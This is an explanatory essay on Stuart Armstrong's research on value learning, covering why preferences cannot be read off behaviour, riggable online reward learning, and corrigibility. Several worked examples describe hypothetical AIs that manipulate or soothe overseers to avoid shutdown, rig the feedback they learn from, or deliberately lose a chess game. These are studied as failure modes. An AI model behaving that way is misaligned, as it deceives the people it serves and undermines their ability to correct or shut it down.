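# Stuart Armstrong on rigged preference learning and the definition of manipulation

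## How an AI can learn what people want

Value learning is the part of AI safety research that studies how an AI system could find out what people want, so that nobody has to specify it all beforehand. Researchers mostly try to infer people's values from their behaviour, as de Font-Reaulx notes in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (2025), even though people care about much more than their actions show.

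Stuart Armstrong, a mathematician and philosopher, has written since at least 2015 about how an AI can fail to learn what people want. Three of his claims bear on whether it can succeed at all. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017), which appeared at the NeurIPS machine-learning conference in 2018, Armstrong and Mindermann argue that behaviour alone cannot reveal a person's preferences, because the observer must first assume something about how rational that person is. In *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (2020), Armstrong, Leike and colleagues show that an AI that learns its goal while already pursuing it may be able to steer what it learns. In a 2019 forum post, *How much can value learning be disentangled*, Armstrong suggests that nobody may be able to define manipulation usefully without bringing in human values. Both papers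 contain proofs, while the post gives what Armstrong calls his "current feeling", which reverses his earlier intuition.

All three works date from Armstrong's years at the Future of Humanity Institute, an Oxford University centre that studied threats to human survival. According to his AI Speakers Agency profile (*Dr. Stuart Armstrong*), he studied mathematics at Cambridge, took a doctorate in it at Oxford and worked in biotechnology before spending about a decade at the institute. In 2021 he and the researcher Rebecca Gorman founded Aligned AI, a company that works on making AI systems follow human values. Gorman told Fortune (2023) that they met at a talk he gave on how an AI will misjudge what a person wants if its only evidence is the person's behaviour. In spring 2026 the agency still listed him as the company's Chief Technology Officer.

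### A robot that does not know its job

An AI that plans needs a measure of success. This is usually a reward function, a rule that scores outcomes or actions and so represents what a person or an AI is trying to achieve. Armstrong explains the idea with a household robot in another forum post, *Reward function learning: the value function*. The owner has switched the robot on without telling it whether to cook or wash. Two uncooked pizzas lie one step to its north, and a splatter of mud lies one step to its south. The cooking reward function gives half a point for each pizza cooked, and the washing reward function gives half a point for cleaning up the mud. Both deduct a twentieth of a point for every turn the robot stays on, to encourage it to finish quickly.

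A policy specifies what an agent does in every situation. In a world this small, "go north, cook, switch off" is nearly a complete policy. It earns 0.95 points if the owner wanted cooking. If the owner wanted washing, it earns nothing for the pizzas and loses 0.05 points for the turn.

Regret measures the damage: it is how much less reward a policy earns than the best available policy would. Armstrong and Mindermann write it as Reg(π, R) = V\*(R) − V(π, R), where V(π, R) is the total reward that policy π can expect under reward function R, and V\*(R) is the most that any policy can expect. Armstrong's scoring rules give these figures for the robot:

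| Policy | Reward if the owner wants cooking | Reward if the owner wants washing | Regret (cooking / washing) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cook only | 0.95 | −0.05 | 0 / 0.5 |
| Wash only | −0.05 | 0.45 | 1 / 0 |
| Cook, then wash | 0.85 | 0.35 | 0.1 / 0.1 |

The robot's best policy depends on its prior, the probabilities it assigns before it sees any evidence. Armstrong's robot initially assigns a probability of one half to each job. On that prior, cooking alone has an expected reward of 0.45, washing alone 0.2, and doing both 0.6. A robot that doesn't know its job should therefore do both, though it gets 0.1 less reward than a robot that does know.

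### Why designers let the AI learn its goal

With only two possible jobs, a programmer could simply write down the right reward function. Real tasks are harder to specify. Armstrong and colleagues compare the work to designing the scoring rules of a game. In their account, the designer typically starts with a proxy, a simple reward function that seems to fit the user's goal. Testing then shows that the agent can score well through some easy behaviour the user didn't intend. The designer adds a requirement, and the cycle repeats. Armstrong and Mindermann cite the boat-racing game CoastRunners, where an agent never finished the course because it had found a bug that let it get a high score by crashing round in circles. They expect such failures to become more frequent and more serious as AI systems take on harder tasks at speeds that rule out constant supervision.

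The alternative is to have the system learn the reward function from people. It could also copy what people do, but imitation works poorly when the system has to outperform the people it learns from or act in surroundings they never faced. A reward function is also usually a far shorter description of a task than a policy. "Finish the race quickly" takes a few words, while a policy has to specify an action for every position of the boat.

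An AI can learn what people want partly from what they do. In standard reinforcement learning, an agent starts from a reward function and learns a policy that scores well on it. Inverse reinforcement learning starts from a person's observed behaviour and infers the reward function that would account for it. This requires an assumption about how people's wants lead to their actions. The earliest versions assumed that people act optimally. A common later version assumes "noisy rationality", meaning that people choose an action with probability proportional to the exponential of its value, so they mostly do what suits them best and make serious mistakes less often than minor ones.

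Suppose the household robot watches its owner, who each evening either cooks or washes the floor, and suppose the figures in the table's first two rows also apply to her. Under noisy rationality, an owner who wants cooking cooks on about 73% of evenings, and an owner who wants washing still cooks on about 38%. Seeing her cook one evening raises the robot's probability that she wants cooking from its prior of 50% to about 66%, and five such evenings in a row raise it to about 96%. These probabilities depend on the assumed link between what the owner wants and what she does, which Armstrong and Mindermann question.

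The other source is human feedback, where people judge the system's behaviour instead of supplying their own. In a method that Paul Christiano and colleagues published in 2017, people watch two short clips of an agent and pick the one where it behaves better, and the system fits a reward function to their choices. Developers have since trained chatbots in much the same way. Armstrong and colleagues regard keeping a person involved as especially powerful, because the person can correct a bad reward function when the agent finds a way to exploit it.

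### Learning first, or learning on the job

Reward learning usually happens in two stages. The system first learns a reward function from people's answers. The designers then hold that function fixed, and the system optimises for it. Nothing is optimising for the reward function while people are still giving their answers.

Online learning merges the stages, so the AI pursues its goal while it is still learning what the goal is. This is useful because many exploits come to light only once an agent is at work, and a system that stopped learning before then can no longer learn from the correction. But merging the stages can also let the agent influence the evidence it learns from. In *Reward function learning: the value function*, Armstrong compares this to an agent that looks up what is right on a list. If the agent can write on the list as well as read it, it can change the answer instead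 of looking it up. He warns that a read-only list can easily become writable as the agent grows more powerful.

Armstrong adds two levers to the robot's world, one that sets its reward function to cooking and one that sets it to washing, and has the robot maximise whichever function is in force at the end. If the robot leaves the levers alone and does both jobs, it still earns 0.6. But it earns 0.8, even after the deduction for extra turns, if it cooks the pizzas, walks to the cooking lever, pushes it and switches off. The robot has then chosen the goal that earns it more reward without learning anything about what its owner wants.

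Suppose the robot learns from its owner instead of from the levers, and her answer depends partly on how it phrases the question. "Cook" is worth up to 0.95 to the robot and "wash" at most 0.45, so the robot benefits from a phrasing that tends to produce "cook", whether or not that answer is true. In online learning, as Armstrong and colleagues put it, "the human's feedback is now an optimisation *target*". They add that people have many biases and inconsistencies which an agent might exploit even by accident. The robot could do this without any ill will towards its owner if its search for high-scoring policies happens to include ones that influence her answer.

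Armstrong (2015) had already observed, in *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents*, that an agent that will learn new values later still acts on its current ones, and so has a motive to interfere with the learning. The 2020 paper examines how far an agent can influence the result, and which ways of learning prevent this.

### Corrigibility and the off switch

If an AI might learn the wrong goal, its designers will want to be able to step in. Corrigibility is an AI's disposition to let people correct, change or shut it down without resisting or manipulating them. Armstrong co-wrote *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015), which introduced this standard term and set four minimum conditions. The AI must tolerate, and preferably assist, its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off. It must not try to manipulate or deceive them. It should tend to repair broken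 safety measures, or at least report the fault. And it must preserve the programmers' ability to correct it even as it modifies itself or builds other systems.

An AI that is still learning its goal is not necessarily corrigible, as an example from Soares and colleagues shows. Programmers tell an AI to maximise people's internal satisfaction and leave it to learn what satisfies them, expecting that they can object if it does something alarming. The AI is uncertain about what satisfies people, but it is fixed on the mistaken goal of maximising their internal satisfaction. It therefore has a reason to learn whether opiates or stimulants work better, and to resist being switched off, since that would end the drugging.

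An off switch is a simple example of the problem. Soares and colleagues consider an AI that earns its ordinary reward if nobody presses a shutdown button, and a fixed shutdown reward if somebody presses it and the AI then shuts down. Suppose the ordinary work is worth 10 points, shutting down is worth 2, and there is an even chance that the programmers will press the button. The AI can expect 6 points. Now suppose it can soothe the programmers, which reduces the value of its ordinary work to 9 points but cuts the chance of a press to one in ten. It can then expect 8.3 points, so it will soothe them. If the shutdown reward is raised to 20, the AI gains by getting the button pressed, and Soares and colleagues point out that it might deliberately do something harmful to achieve this. They prove that the first problem arises whenever the shutdown reward is low enough, and the second whenever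 it is high enough. In this simple model, making the two cases worth the same removes the incentive, but the paper offers no design that meets all of its requirements.

Physical resistance, such as disabling the button, is easier to describe than manipulation. But an AI that talks its overseers out of pressing the button has escaped correction just as surely as one that cuts the wire, even though the button still works. A definition of corrigibility that covers only physical resistance therefore misses the case that matters most with a persuasive system. The second of the four conditions covers this case, but it is clear only if "manipulate" is clearly defined.

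Designers also can't simply add a penalty for manipulation to the reward function. Soares and colleagues object that the AI would still gain from misleading its programmers, so the penalty would lead it to look for ways to influence them that the penalty's definition doesn't cover. They would rather build a system in which the incentive to mislead never arises.

Soares and colleagues prove their result about low shutdown rewards without defining manipulation. The proof needs only an action that has some downside for the AI and makes the programmers less likely to press the shutdown button. They say outright that this description is neither necessary nor sufficient for manipulation. For example, an AI might take extra trouble to make sure that a system it has built is itself corrigible, and the programmers, seeing this, might rightly decide not to press the button. That fits the description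 just as the soothing talk does, because it takes effort and makes a press less likely.

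## Can a person's preferences be read off their behaviour?

The household robot could learn from its owner's evenings only because it assumed noisy rationality. Real people also make systematic mistakes that random noise doesn't describe, such as planning badly, forgetting things and giving in to temptation. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore ask what an observer could infer without assuming how rational a person is. To make the observer's task as easy as possible, they suppose it already knows the person's whole policy. It can predict what she will do in every situation, so watching her for longer would add nothing.

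### Wants and planners

Armstrong and Mindermann represent a person as a pair (p, R). The reward function R describes what she wants, and the planner p maps it to a policy p(R), which describes what she does. The planner contains all of her rationality and biases. If the observed policy is π, any pair with p(R) = π is a decomposition of π. The observer sees only π and has to work out p and R together.

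Suppose a host offers a woman cake or fruit, and she takes the cake. Her friends would say she wants to be healthy but gives in to temptation. In their decomposition, the reward function scores fruit above cake, and the planner pursues high scores except when something sweet is within reach. A stranger might think she prefers cake and acts accordingly. Both decompositions predict her choice.

Armstrong and Mindermann's first theorem generalises this. For every policy and every reward function, some planner produces that policy from that reward function. The one-line proof uses a planner that outputs the policy whatever reward function it receives.

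For example, suppose the woman has only three possible reward functions: cake scores higher, fruit scores higher, or they score the same. A planner assigns cake or fruit to each of the three, so there are eight planners and 24 pairs of planner and reward function. Her taking the cake eliminates twelve pairs, leaving four planners for each reward function. An observer that started with all 24 pairs equally likely still gives each reward function a probability of one third, so it has learned nothing about which one she has.

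Researchers already knew of milder ambiguities. An observer can't tell whether every reward has been doubled, but this is harmless because doubling doesn't change what a person should do. If the cake was on the left, she may just prefer things on the left, but swapping the plates would settle that. The new ambiguity remains even after the observer has seen her in every situation. Assuming full rationality doesn't remove every ambiguity either. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) surveys how economists and machine-learning researchers infer preferences. Both fields assume that people choose rationally, but several reward functions can still explain the same choices.

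An AI that acts on a wrong guess can do a lot of damage. Suppose it chooses the woman's food, and rewards run from −1 to 1. If it always serves cake, and she in fact scores cake at −1 and fruit at 1, its regret is 2 per meal, the worst possible. Serving each half the time lowers the worst case to 1, and no other mix does better. Tom Everitt and colleagues proved the general version in 2017, for agents that see a corrupted reward signal:

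max over R of Reg(π, R) ≥ ½ × (max over π′ and R of Reg(π′, R))

Here π is the AI's own policy. Whatever policy the AI follows, there is some reward function under which its regret is at least half the largest regret any policy could have. The AI can't rule out that reward function, because the woman's behaviour rules out none. For that reason, a NeurIPS reviewer of Armstrong and Mindermann's submission saw little new in this part, and advised them to emphasise their result about simplicity.

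Armstrong and Mindermann also connect the result with David Hume's argument that nobody can conclude what "ought" to be from what "is" without an extra premise. Here, behaviour is the "is" and the reward function is the "ought", because the reward function sets the standard by which the behaviour succeeds or fails.

### Three useless explanations

Some decompositions fit the behaviour perfectly but give no useful account of what the person wants. Armstrong and Mindermann call these degenerate and construct three of them. The table lists all three alongside the friends' explanation.

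| Decomposition | What she wants | How she acts on it | What an AI serving that want would do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensible | Health, so fruit scores above cake | Pursues what she wants but gives in to temptation | Help her to choose fruit |
| Indifferent planner, zero reward (p_π, 0) | Nothing: every action scores 0 | Follows her policy whatever the reward function | Anything at all |
| Greedy planner (p_g, R_π) | To do exactly what she does: cake 1, fruit 0 | Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | Keep her doing what she does |
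| Anti-greedy planner (−p_g, −R_π) | To avoid exactly what she does: cake −1, fruit 0 | Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | Keep her from doing what she does |

The anti-greedy explanation happens to match her friends' view that fruit would be better than cake, but it also implies that she hates brushing her teeth, seeing those friends and everything else she chooses to do.

### Why simplicity does not help

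Scientists face a similar problem when many hypotheses fit their data, and they usually resolve it with Occam's razor, the preference for the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a description of something. A million nines in a row have low complexity because a very short program can print them, while a million random digits need a program that contains almost all of them. An observer that applies the razor gives a higher prior probability to decompositions with shorter programs, typically halving the probability for each extra bit.

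This does not rule out the degenerate pairs, because they are short too. Running the planner on the reward function in the shortest decomposition of the woman's policy produces the policy, so a program for the policy need be hardly any longer than that decomposition. A few more lines turn the policy into any of the degenerate pairs. The indifferent planner ignores its input and outputs the policy. The reward function R_π returns 1 if an action is the one the policy would take. The greedy planner is a loop that compares the available actions and keeps the best.

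The razor is just as bad at distinguishing a set of wants from its exact opposite. Armstrong and Mindermann define −p as the planner that does with R what p would do with −R. Applying −p to −R gives the same policy as applying p to R, because the two minus signs cancel. The sensible account of the woman therefore has an opposite that fits her behaviour equally well, in which she wants to be ill but is bad at pursuing that goal. On this account, she exercises and eats vegetables out of weakness, and gets what she wants only when she takes the cake.

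These results depend on the programming language. Someone could devise a language in which the friends' explanation is the single symbol 0 and every other decomposition is enormously long. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore call a language reasonable if the conversions just described never add more than a small number c of bits. For such languages they prove that the degenerate pairs come within c bits of the shortest decomposition, and that (p, R) and (−p, −R) differ in length by at most c bits. They leave it to intuition how small c should be.

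Even a small difference in length can matter, though. If each bit halves the prior probability, a decomposition that is 20 bits longer starts out about a million times less likely. So the proofs still allow the sensible pair to be the shortest and by far the most probable. They are more troubling in the case of the twin, which may be no longer than the sensible pair. Changing a search for the highest score into a search for the lowest needn't lengthen a program, and a reward function for illness needn't be longer than one for health.

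Other measures of simplicity don't obviously do better. One alternative also counts a program's running time. The indifferent planner still passes, because it takes about as long to run as the policy itself. The greedy planner is slower, since it has to run the policy once for every available action, but it can avoid this if it can read the reward function's code. Another proposal requires the planner and the reward function to be about equally complex. This excludes all three degenerate pairs, but a new pair could meet the requirement by using the indifferent planner in half of all situations and the greedy planner in the rest.

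### Is the sensible explanation longer?

The conclusion that the razor picks a degenerate pair also requires the sensible pair to be clearly longer than the minimum. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that it is and support this with qualitative arguments. A proof would need a formal definition of "sensible", which would probably be enough to solve the original problem.

Their main argument is that a sensible pair has to contain much more information than a degenerate one. It must specify, for every situation, how far the person's action falls short of what she wants. In one experiment they cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers changed how much they would pay for goods. This effect, called anchoring, seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. A sensible pair has to include the size of every such effect. The degenerate pairs don't, because the woman never errs with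 the indifferent or greedy planner, and errs by the same amount at every step with the anti-greedy planner.

They also point out that people's judgements of rationality vary. Americans and Indians have explained the same behaviour in different ways, and some people changed their minds about the rational answer to a puzzle when experimenters argued with them. What counts as a sensible decomposition therefore depends partly on whose judgement is used. Philosophers and economists have also long looked, without success, for a simple rule for inferring what people want from their behaviour. The best-known attempt, the economists' notion of revealed preference, assumes that people want what they choose. Taken too far, this assumption implies that people wanted all their failures.

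A reviewer told Armstrong and Mindermann that this step needed more rigorous support, though their reply persuaded the reviewer to raise the paper's score.

The AI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo made the same point in an online exchange with Armstrong. He argued that something very complex can still be part of the shortest way to produce something else. Perhaps the shortest program for the woman's behaviour computes it from a desire for health and a weakness for cake. The indifferent planner, which only repeats her policy, would then contain that whole computation. Each degenerate pair would be slightly longer than the sensible one, so the sensible pair would be the correct choice under Occam's razor.

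Kokotajlo added that the argument would count equally against physics. Physicists explain events by laws and initial conditions. A degenerate theory could have empty initial conditions and a single law that lists everything that ever happens. This theory would be barely more complex than the shortest explanation. The true laws are complex, and physicists haven't finished finding them. Yet few people would give up Occam's razor in physics.

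Armstrong replied that a sensible pair has to produce both the behaviour and a labelling of which parts of it are biases. It must label anchoring as a bias, and paying more for better-tasting chocolate as a preference. He compared the decompositions to two compressed files. One unpacks into a picture and a blank page, the other into the same picture and a second, intricate one. The second file has to be larger unless the second picture follows from the first in some simple way. Kokotajlo objected that this assumes the point in dispute, since on his hypothesis the biases do follow from the shortest program for the behaviour. Armstrong accepted that this was possible, but took the failure to find a simple way to derive them as evidence against it.

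Another participant gave a better answer to the comparison with physics, which was that a physicist sees the laws act on countless states of the world, because each moment is an input and the next is an output. The woman's observer sees her planner act on only one reward function, her own, so it never learns what the same planner would do with different wants. It would need to know that to separate the planner from the reward function.

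Kokotajlo is right that Armstrong and Mindermann haven't proved that the simplest decomposition is degenerate. But his hypothesis gives an AI no way to check whether the simplest decomposition is the right one. Every decomposition predicts the same behaviour, so nothing the woman does could show that the AI had picked the wrong one. An AI that trusts the simplest is already assuming something about what she wants. Kokotajlo also suspected that the razor would not be enough, but for a different reason. He expected a mature theory of the brain to describe many interacting parts, leaving people to argue about which of them count as a person's wants.

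### What people say they want

The woman might say, while eating the cake, that she really shouldn't. Another suggestion in the exchange was that such remarks are evidence about the decomposition, since someone who wanted nothing would be unlikely to claim to want to be healthy. Armstrong answered that speech is also behaviour, so an observer still needs some way to decide whether people mean what they say. The woman may be sincere, or she may love cake and want to seem disciplined. The indifferent planner also fits, since it produces the remark as well as the bite.

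In *Learning human preferences*, Armstrong (2020) considers how far a few labelled examples could help a system learn preferences. Programmers might tell it that anchoring is a bias, or that people are at least weakly rational. In his optimistic scenario, these labels are enough for the system to learn what a preference is. It can then use psychology papers and fiction as evidence, and recognise lies and exaggerations in them. In his pessimistic scenario, biases and preferences are too entangled. He thinks anchoring is formally very close to a taste, and quite unlike hindsight bias or racial bias. A system with only a few labels would misclassify whatever they don't cover, and making it more intelligent wouldn't fix this.

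Chatbots trained on human writing make the optimistic scenario easier to imagine than it was in 2020. They can explain that someone who takes the cake may wish she had taken the fruit. But a model trained to predict what people write has learned how people usually judge one another. A designer who treats its answer as the truth about this woman assumes that the usual judgement is right about her.

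Sammy Martin, commenting on Armstrong's post, proposed comparing what people do with what they approve of, since the two often have different biases. The woman may choose the cake but approve of an AI that serves her fruit. That mismatch is informative, but the observer still has to decide whether her choice or her approval better reflects what she wants. Martin expected the method to reduce the number of assumptions without removing them all.

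### Recent attempts to learn from biased behaviour

The natural proposal of having a system learn a person's wants and biases together does not work "without more assumptions", according to the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah. He wrote this in introducing *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever…*, a forum version of Armstrong's argument. Work published in 2025 and 2026 is consistent with Shah's view.

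Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues (2025), in *Supervised Reward Inference*, train a neural network on examples for which they know both the behaviour and the reward function. The network can then infer rewards from very poor behaviour. In one simulated task, a robot arm had to pick up and place an object, but the demonstrations only reached towards the goal. A policy trained on the inferred rewards covered 82% of the distance to the goal, against 90% for one trained on the true rewards. Methods that imitate the demonstrator made no progress. But the training needs examples with known rewards. A simulator can supply these, but nobody has them for people's deepest wants. The new behaviour must also come from the same distribution as the training examples. Schwarzer and colleagues accept Armstrong and Mindermann's result and say that their data replace an assumption about the planner.

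In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) study people who are still finding out what they like. If a person's average loss from mistakes shrinks to zero over time, an observer can learn which option is best for her, but no method is guaranteed to recover how much she values the others. If she is noisily rational and her own estimates converge on the truth, the observer can learn more about her preferences. Both models assume that learning corrects her mistakes in the long run, so an observer using either one would conclude that a woman who gives in to cake for thirty years wants cake.

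A bias can also affect what people notice. Suppose a bakery sells a customer a good cake on 40% of her visits, but she remembers half of the bad cakes as good. In Biechy, Li and colleagues' model (*From Observation to Intervention*, 2026), she behaves exactly like a customer who remembers accurately and gets a good cake on 70% of visits. They prove that nobody who sees only the actions can tell such customers apart better than by guessing. More records of the same kind wouldn't help. *Provenance and Authorization in Autobiographical Language Models* (2026) contains a short proof that if two possible worlds produce the same records but call for different actions, any procedure based on the records alone is wrong at least half the time in one of them.

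Biechy and colleagues also show that an observer can sometimes do better by intervening. With confirmation bias, the more a person expects success, the more failures she overlooks. If the observer makes sure the cakes are bad, an unbiased customer soon goes elsewhere while the biased one keeps coming back. In simulations where customers stayed free to choose, 27 rounds were enough to separate the two types reliably. The test works because the model already specifies how each type learns and that both want good cakes. It fails for some other biases, such as when a customer remembers some good cakes as bad but never the reverse. Intervention also wouldn't help Armstrong and Mindermann's observer, which already knows how the woman would respond to every possible test.

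### Normative assumptions

All these methods work by adding what Armstrong and Mindermann call normative assumptions, which specify what counts as rational or preferred and can't come from observation alone. People rely on them constantly. The impossibility result applies to human observers too, so if the woman's friends agree about why she took the cake, they must share assumptions that they didn't get from watching her. Armstrong and Mindermann hope that a small set of normative assumptions would be enough and that data could supply the rest. In his 2020 post, Armstrong says that the result matters in practice but isn't an argument for radical scepticism.

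The paper has one appendix on AI systems that override people's wishes and another on a possible source of such assumptions, the algorithm by which a person decides. In its example, Alice is playing poker against Bob. She holds two kings, and the cards on the table give her a full house. Bob would have a better hand only if he held the two remaining tens. That is unlikely, but he has been betting with great confidence. Alice calls his bet.

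She may want Bob's money, in which case she has judged from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may want Bob himself and hope to flatter him by letting him win a large pot, in which case she has judged from his confidence that she will probably lose. The two reward functions are exact opposites in this hand, but both lead her to call.

Armstrong and Mindermann write a short program for each version of Alice. The first estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if it is above one half. The second estimates it from Bob's behaviour and calls if it is below one half. Anyone who could read the program would know which Alice was playing, even though they couldn't tell from her action. A human observer might also find out by watching her play other hands, such as one where she knows Bob's cards, but only because the observer already assumes a lot about how people pursue what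 they want.

Reading the program also requires an assumption. Its variables have names that refer to things like Alice's cards and Bob's behaviour, and the reader has to trust that they stand for what their names suggest. Philosophers call this the symbol grounding problem. It is harder with a real Alice, because nothing in her brain is labelled and an observer would have to work out which patterns of activity represent the cards, Bob or the chance of winning.

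## When an AI can steer the preferences it is meant to learn

Even after an AI's designers have settled their normative assumptions and decided how people's answers should count as evidence of what they want, an AI that pursues its goal while still learning it can influence those answers. To define when this can happen, Armstrong and colleagues use the example of a child who doesn't know whether to become a banker or a doctor. The child asks one parent and accepts the answer permanently. Success is easier in banking, so the banker reward function R_B gives 10 and the doctor reward function R_D gives 1. The parent's answer determines which function is used to score the child.

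### Two conditions on learning

A history records everything an agent has done and observed. The child's complete history has one action and one observation, such as MB for asking the mother and hearing "banker", or FD for asking the father and hearing "doctor". A learning process ρ turns each complete history h into probabilities over reward functions, P(R | h, ρ). The child's process assigns probability 1 to R_B after MB or FB, and to R_D after MD or FD.

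Here the environment μ means the answer each parent would give, so what the child will hear depends on μ. The prior ξ gives the child's initial probability for each possible environment.

A learning process is unriggable if the agent can't shift the reward function it expects to end up with. Armstrong and colleagues average the reward functions, weighting each by its probability: e_ρ(h) = Σ_R P(R | h, ρ) R. The process is unriggable if, after any partial history h′, the expected value of this average is the same for every policy π:

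Σ_h P(h | h′, π, ξ) e_ρ(h) does not depend on π.

For example, suppose a coin toss determines an agent's goal. Looking at the coin makes the agent certain of its goal, but before looking, it still gives each goal a probability of one half. Turning the coin over to show heads changes those probabilities, so a process that allows this is riggable.

An uninfluenceable process meets a stricter condition. The right reward function must depend on facts about the environment that the agent can discover but not set. Formally, there must be a rule η that gives probabilities over reward functions for each environment, such that

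P(R | h, ρ) = Σ_μ P(R | η, μ) P(μ | h, ξ).

The history then matters only as evidence about which environment the agent is in. Every uninfluenceable process is also unriggable, because an agent can't expect its own investigations to shift its beliefs about existing facts in a direction it chooses.

### The same child under three priors

If the child is sure that the parents agree but thinks both answers equally likely, the process is uninfluenceable. The parents' shared answer already determines the right career, and the child can learn it by asking either parent.

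If all four combinations of answers are instead equally likely, "banker" has a probability of one half and the expected reward is 5.5 whichever parent the child asks, so the process is unriggable. But it is influenceable, because no rule η fits the world where the mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor". A child who hears "banker" from the mother becomes certain of R_B but can't tell this world from the one where both parents say "banker", so η must assign R_B to both. By the same reasoning, a child who hears "doctor" from the father becomes certain of R_D, so η would also have to assign R_D to this same world, and it can't assign both.

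If the child knows from the start that the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor", the process is riggable. Asking the mother earns 10 and asking the father earns 1. The child learns nothing from either answer and determines the career by choosing which parent to ask.

### Wasted reward and lost games

Armstrong and colleagues then deduct one point, under both reward functions, if the child asks the mother. The child still asks her, because it then scores 9 rather than 1. But asking her lowers the score under both functions, from 10 to 9 under R_B and from 1 to 0 under R_D. Armstrong and colleagues call this sacrificing reward with certainty. The household robot did the same when it went to push the cooking lever, since the extra turns lowered its score by 0.15 points under either function.

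An agent that maximises reward under an unriggable process never does this. Armstrong and colleagues prove in their Theorem 7 that a process is riggable if and only if some relabelling would make the best policy sacrifice reward with certainty. A relabelling replaces each reward function with another, preserving weighted averages, and leaves the rest of the learning process unchanged. The one-point deduction is a relabelling that causes such a sacrifice. Without it, the child's process is riggable but wastes nothing. So a riggable process need not cause this harm with its actual reward functions, but it would with some others.

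Unriggable processes can also go wrong. In another example, a coin toss decides whether an agent plays White or Black at chess, and the agent's reward function gives 1 if its own side wins. Before the toss, the agent can swap the two reward functions without swapping the sides. Whether or not it swaps, it has an even chance of being rewarded for a White win, so the process is unriggable. The agent will still swap and then play to lose, because losing on purpose is much easier than winning.

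Rohin Shah gives an everyday version in the Alignment Newsletter. A student might get her teacher to set early deadlines for easy projects and late ones for hard projects. The proportion of early deadlines stays the same, but she has still manipulated the teacher.

### How much does uninfluenceability add?

Armstrong and colleagues' Theorem 4 shows that every unriggable process has an uninfluenceable counterpart, defined over a large enough set of environments. The counterpart gives the same probabilities for what the agent will observe and the same average reward function after every history. The best policy depends only on these, so the agent behaves identically under both processes.

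The match can look very artificial, because it can use reward functions that correspond to no parent's answer. For the child with four equally likely combinations of answers, one version uses 1½R_B − ½R_D if both parents would say "banker", 1½R_D − ½R_B if both would say "doctor", and an equal mixture of R_B and R_D if they disagree. If the mother says "banker", the child could be in the first or the third case, and those two functions average to exactly R_B.

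The chess agent also has an uninfluenceable counterpart. A referee could secretly decide beforehand which colour the agent should help to win, then fix the coin so that the agent plays that colour if it hasn't used the swap, and the other colour if it has. The coin still looks fair to the agent. The referee's decision settles the agent's reward function in advance, so the process is uninfluenceable, but the agent still uses the swap and plays to lose. Uninfluenceability alone therefore can't rule out the behaviour that made the chess example alarming.

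Uninfluenceability does protect against new information, as Armstrong pointed out in 2021. When the four combinations of parents' answers are equally likely, the child's process is unriggable only because the two worlds where the parents disagree have the same probability. Suppose the child reads the mother's diary and concludes that she is 80% likely to say "banker", while the father's chance remains 50%. Asking her is now worth 8.2 and asking him 5.5, so the process has become riggable. In Armstrong's uninfluenceable version, a ghost has already chosen the child's career and will possess whichever parent the child asks. Reading the ghost's diary changes the probabilities for both parents equally, so asking either one is still worth the same.

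Even a stable process can learn the wrong thing. In *Learning and manipulating learning*, Armstrong's introduction to the paper, an AI tries to find out whether people prefer cake or death from two guards, one of whom always lies. If it immediately asks one at random and adopts his answer, it is properly learning a fact it doesn't control, though the guard may have lied. Identifying the honest guard first and then asking him seems more sensible, but that process is riggable because the AI doesn't commit to anything until it is certain. If death is easier to provide and the honest guard seems likely to say "cake", the AI can avoid asking him.

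### The envelope

Armstrong and colleagues offer a way to make any learning process uninfluenceable, which they explain using the example of a reward function written in an envelope. An AI told to maximise the reward function that somebody put in the envelope an hour ago can't change it, but an AI told to maximise whatever the envelope will contain in an hour can write the contents itself. They would instead have the AI maximise what the envelope would have contained in an hour if nobody had switched the AI on. The AI can still write its own message, but that message is no evidence of what would otherwise have been there.

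In the general version, the designers choose a default policy π and define the right reward function as the one the original process would have produced under that policy:

P(R | η_π, μ) = Σ_h P(h | π, μ) P(R | h, ρ).

The AI doesn't have to follow the default policy. It only has to work out what would have happened if it had.

Armstrong and colleagues tested this on a simulated robot in a four-by-three grid. Money is one step north of the robot, a stethoscope one step south, the father one step west and the mother two steps east. Reaching the money gives a reward of 10 under R_B, reaching the stethoscope gives a reward of 1 under R_D, and every turn subtracts 0.1 under both. A standard agent adopts the first answer it hears, or gives each career a probability of one half if it asks nobody. The counterfactual agent's default policy is to go to the mother, so it treats whichever career she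 would name as the right one.

Both agents used Q-learning, a trial-and-error method that estimates how much reward each action will eventually bring. Armstrong and colleagues ran the training 1,000 times for each set-up. They scored both agents by the career the mother would name.

| What the agent knows beforehand | What the standard agent learns to do | Standard agent's true reward | Counterfactual agent's true reward |
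|---|---|---|---|
| The mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor" | Visit the mother, then take the money | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both will say "doctor" | Ask nobody and take the money | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| All four combinations are equally likely | Ask the father, who is nearer, and do as he says | 2.45 | 5.0 |
| The parents agree, but either answer is equally likely | Ask the father and do as he says | 5.2 | 5.2 |

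In the first case, the standard agent asks the mother a question whose answer it already knows, because R_B doesn't fully count until it hears her say "banker." In the second, it refuses to ask because either parent would commit it to the less rewarding career. It calculates that it earns 4.9, since it still gives banking a probability of one half. In the third, it calculates that it earns 5.2, but the father's answer is wrong whenever the parents disagree.

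The counterfactual agent did better partly because Armstrong and colleagues treated its learning process as the correct one. If the father had been the better judge, the same agent would have followed the wrong parent. The experiment still shows that an ordinary learning algorithm finds these bad policies without prompting.

### The price of the remedy

The counterfactual method works only if the designers first choose the default policy and define what counts as "asking" or a "parent", which raises the symbol grounding problem again. Armstrong and colleagues also concede that if people can modify a learning process while it runs, "it will almost certainly be riggable". The method therefore conflicts with the main reason for having an AI learn while it operates, which was to keep such corrections possible. They suggest looking for compromises that are "almost unriggable" but easier to change.

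An appendix to the paper gives an algebraic alternative. After each action, it adds a correction to the learned reward function that cancels any shift the action was expected to cause. This makes the process unriggable, but it can again produce functions such as 1½R − ½R′, which may not resemble anything the designers intended.

### Protecting the person as well as the learning

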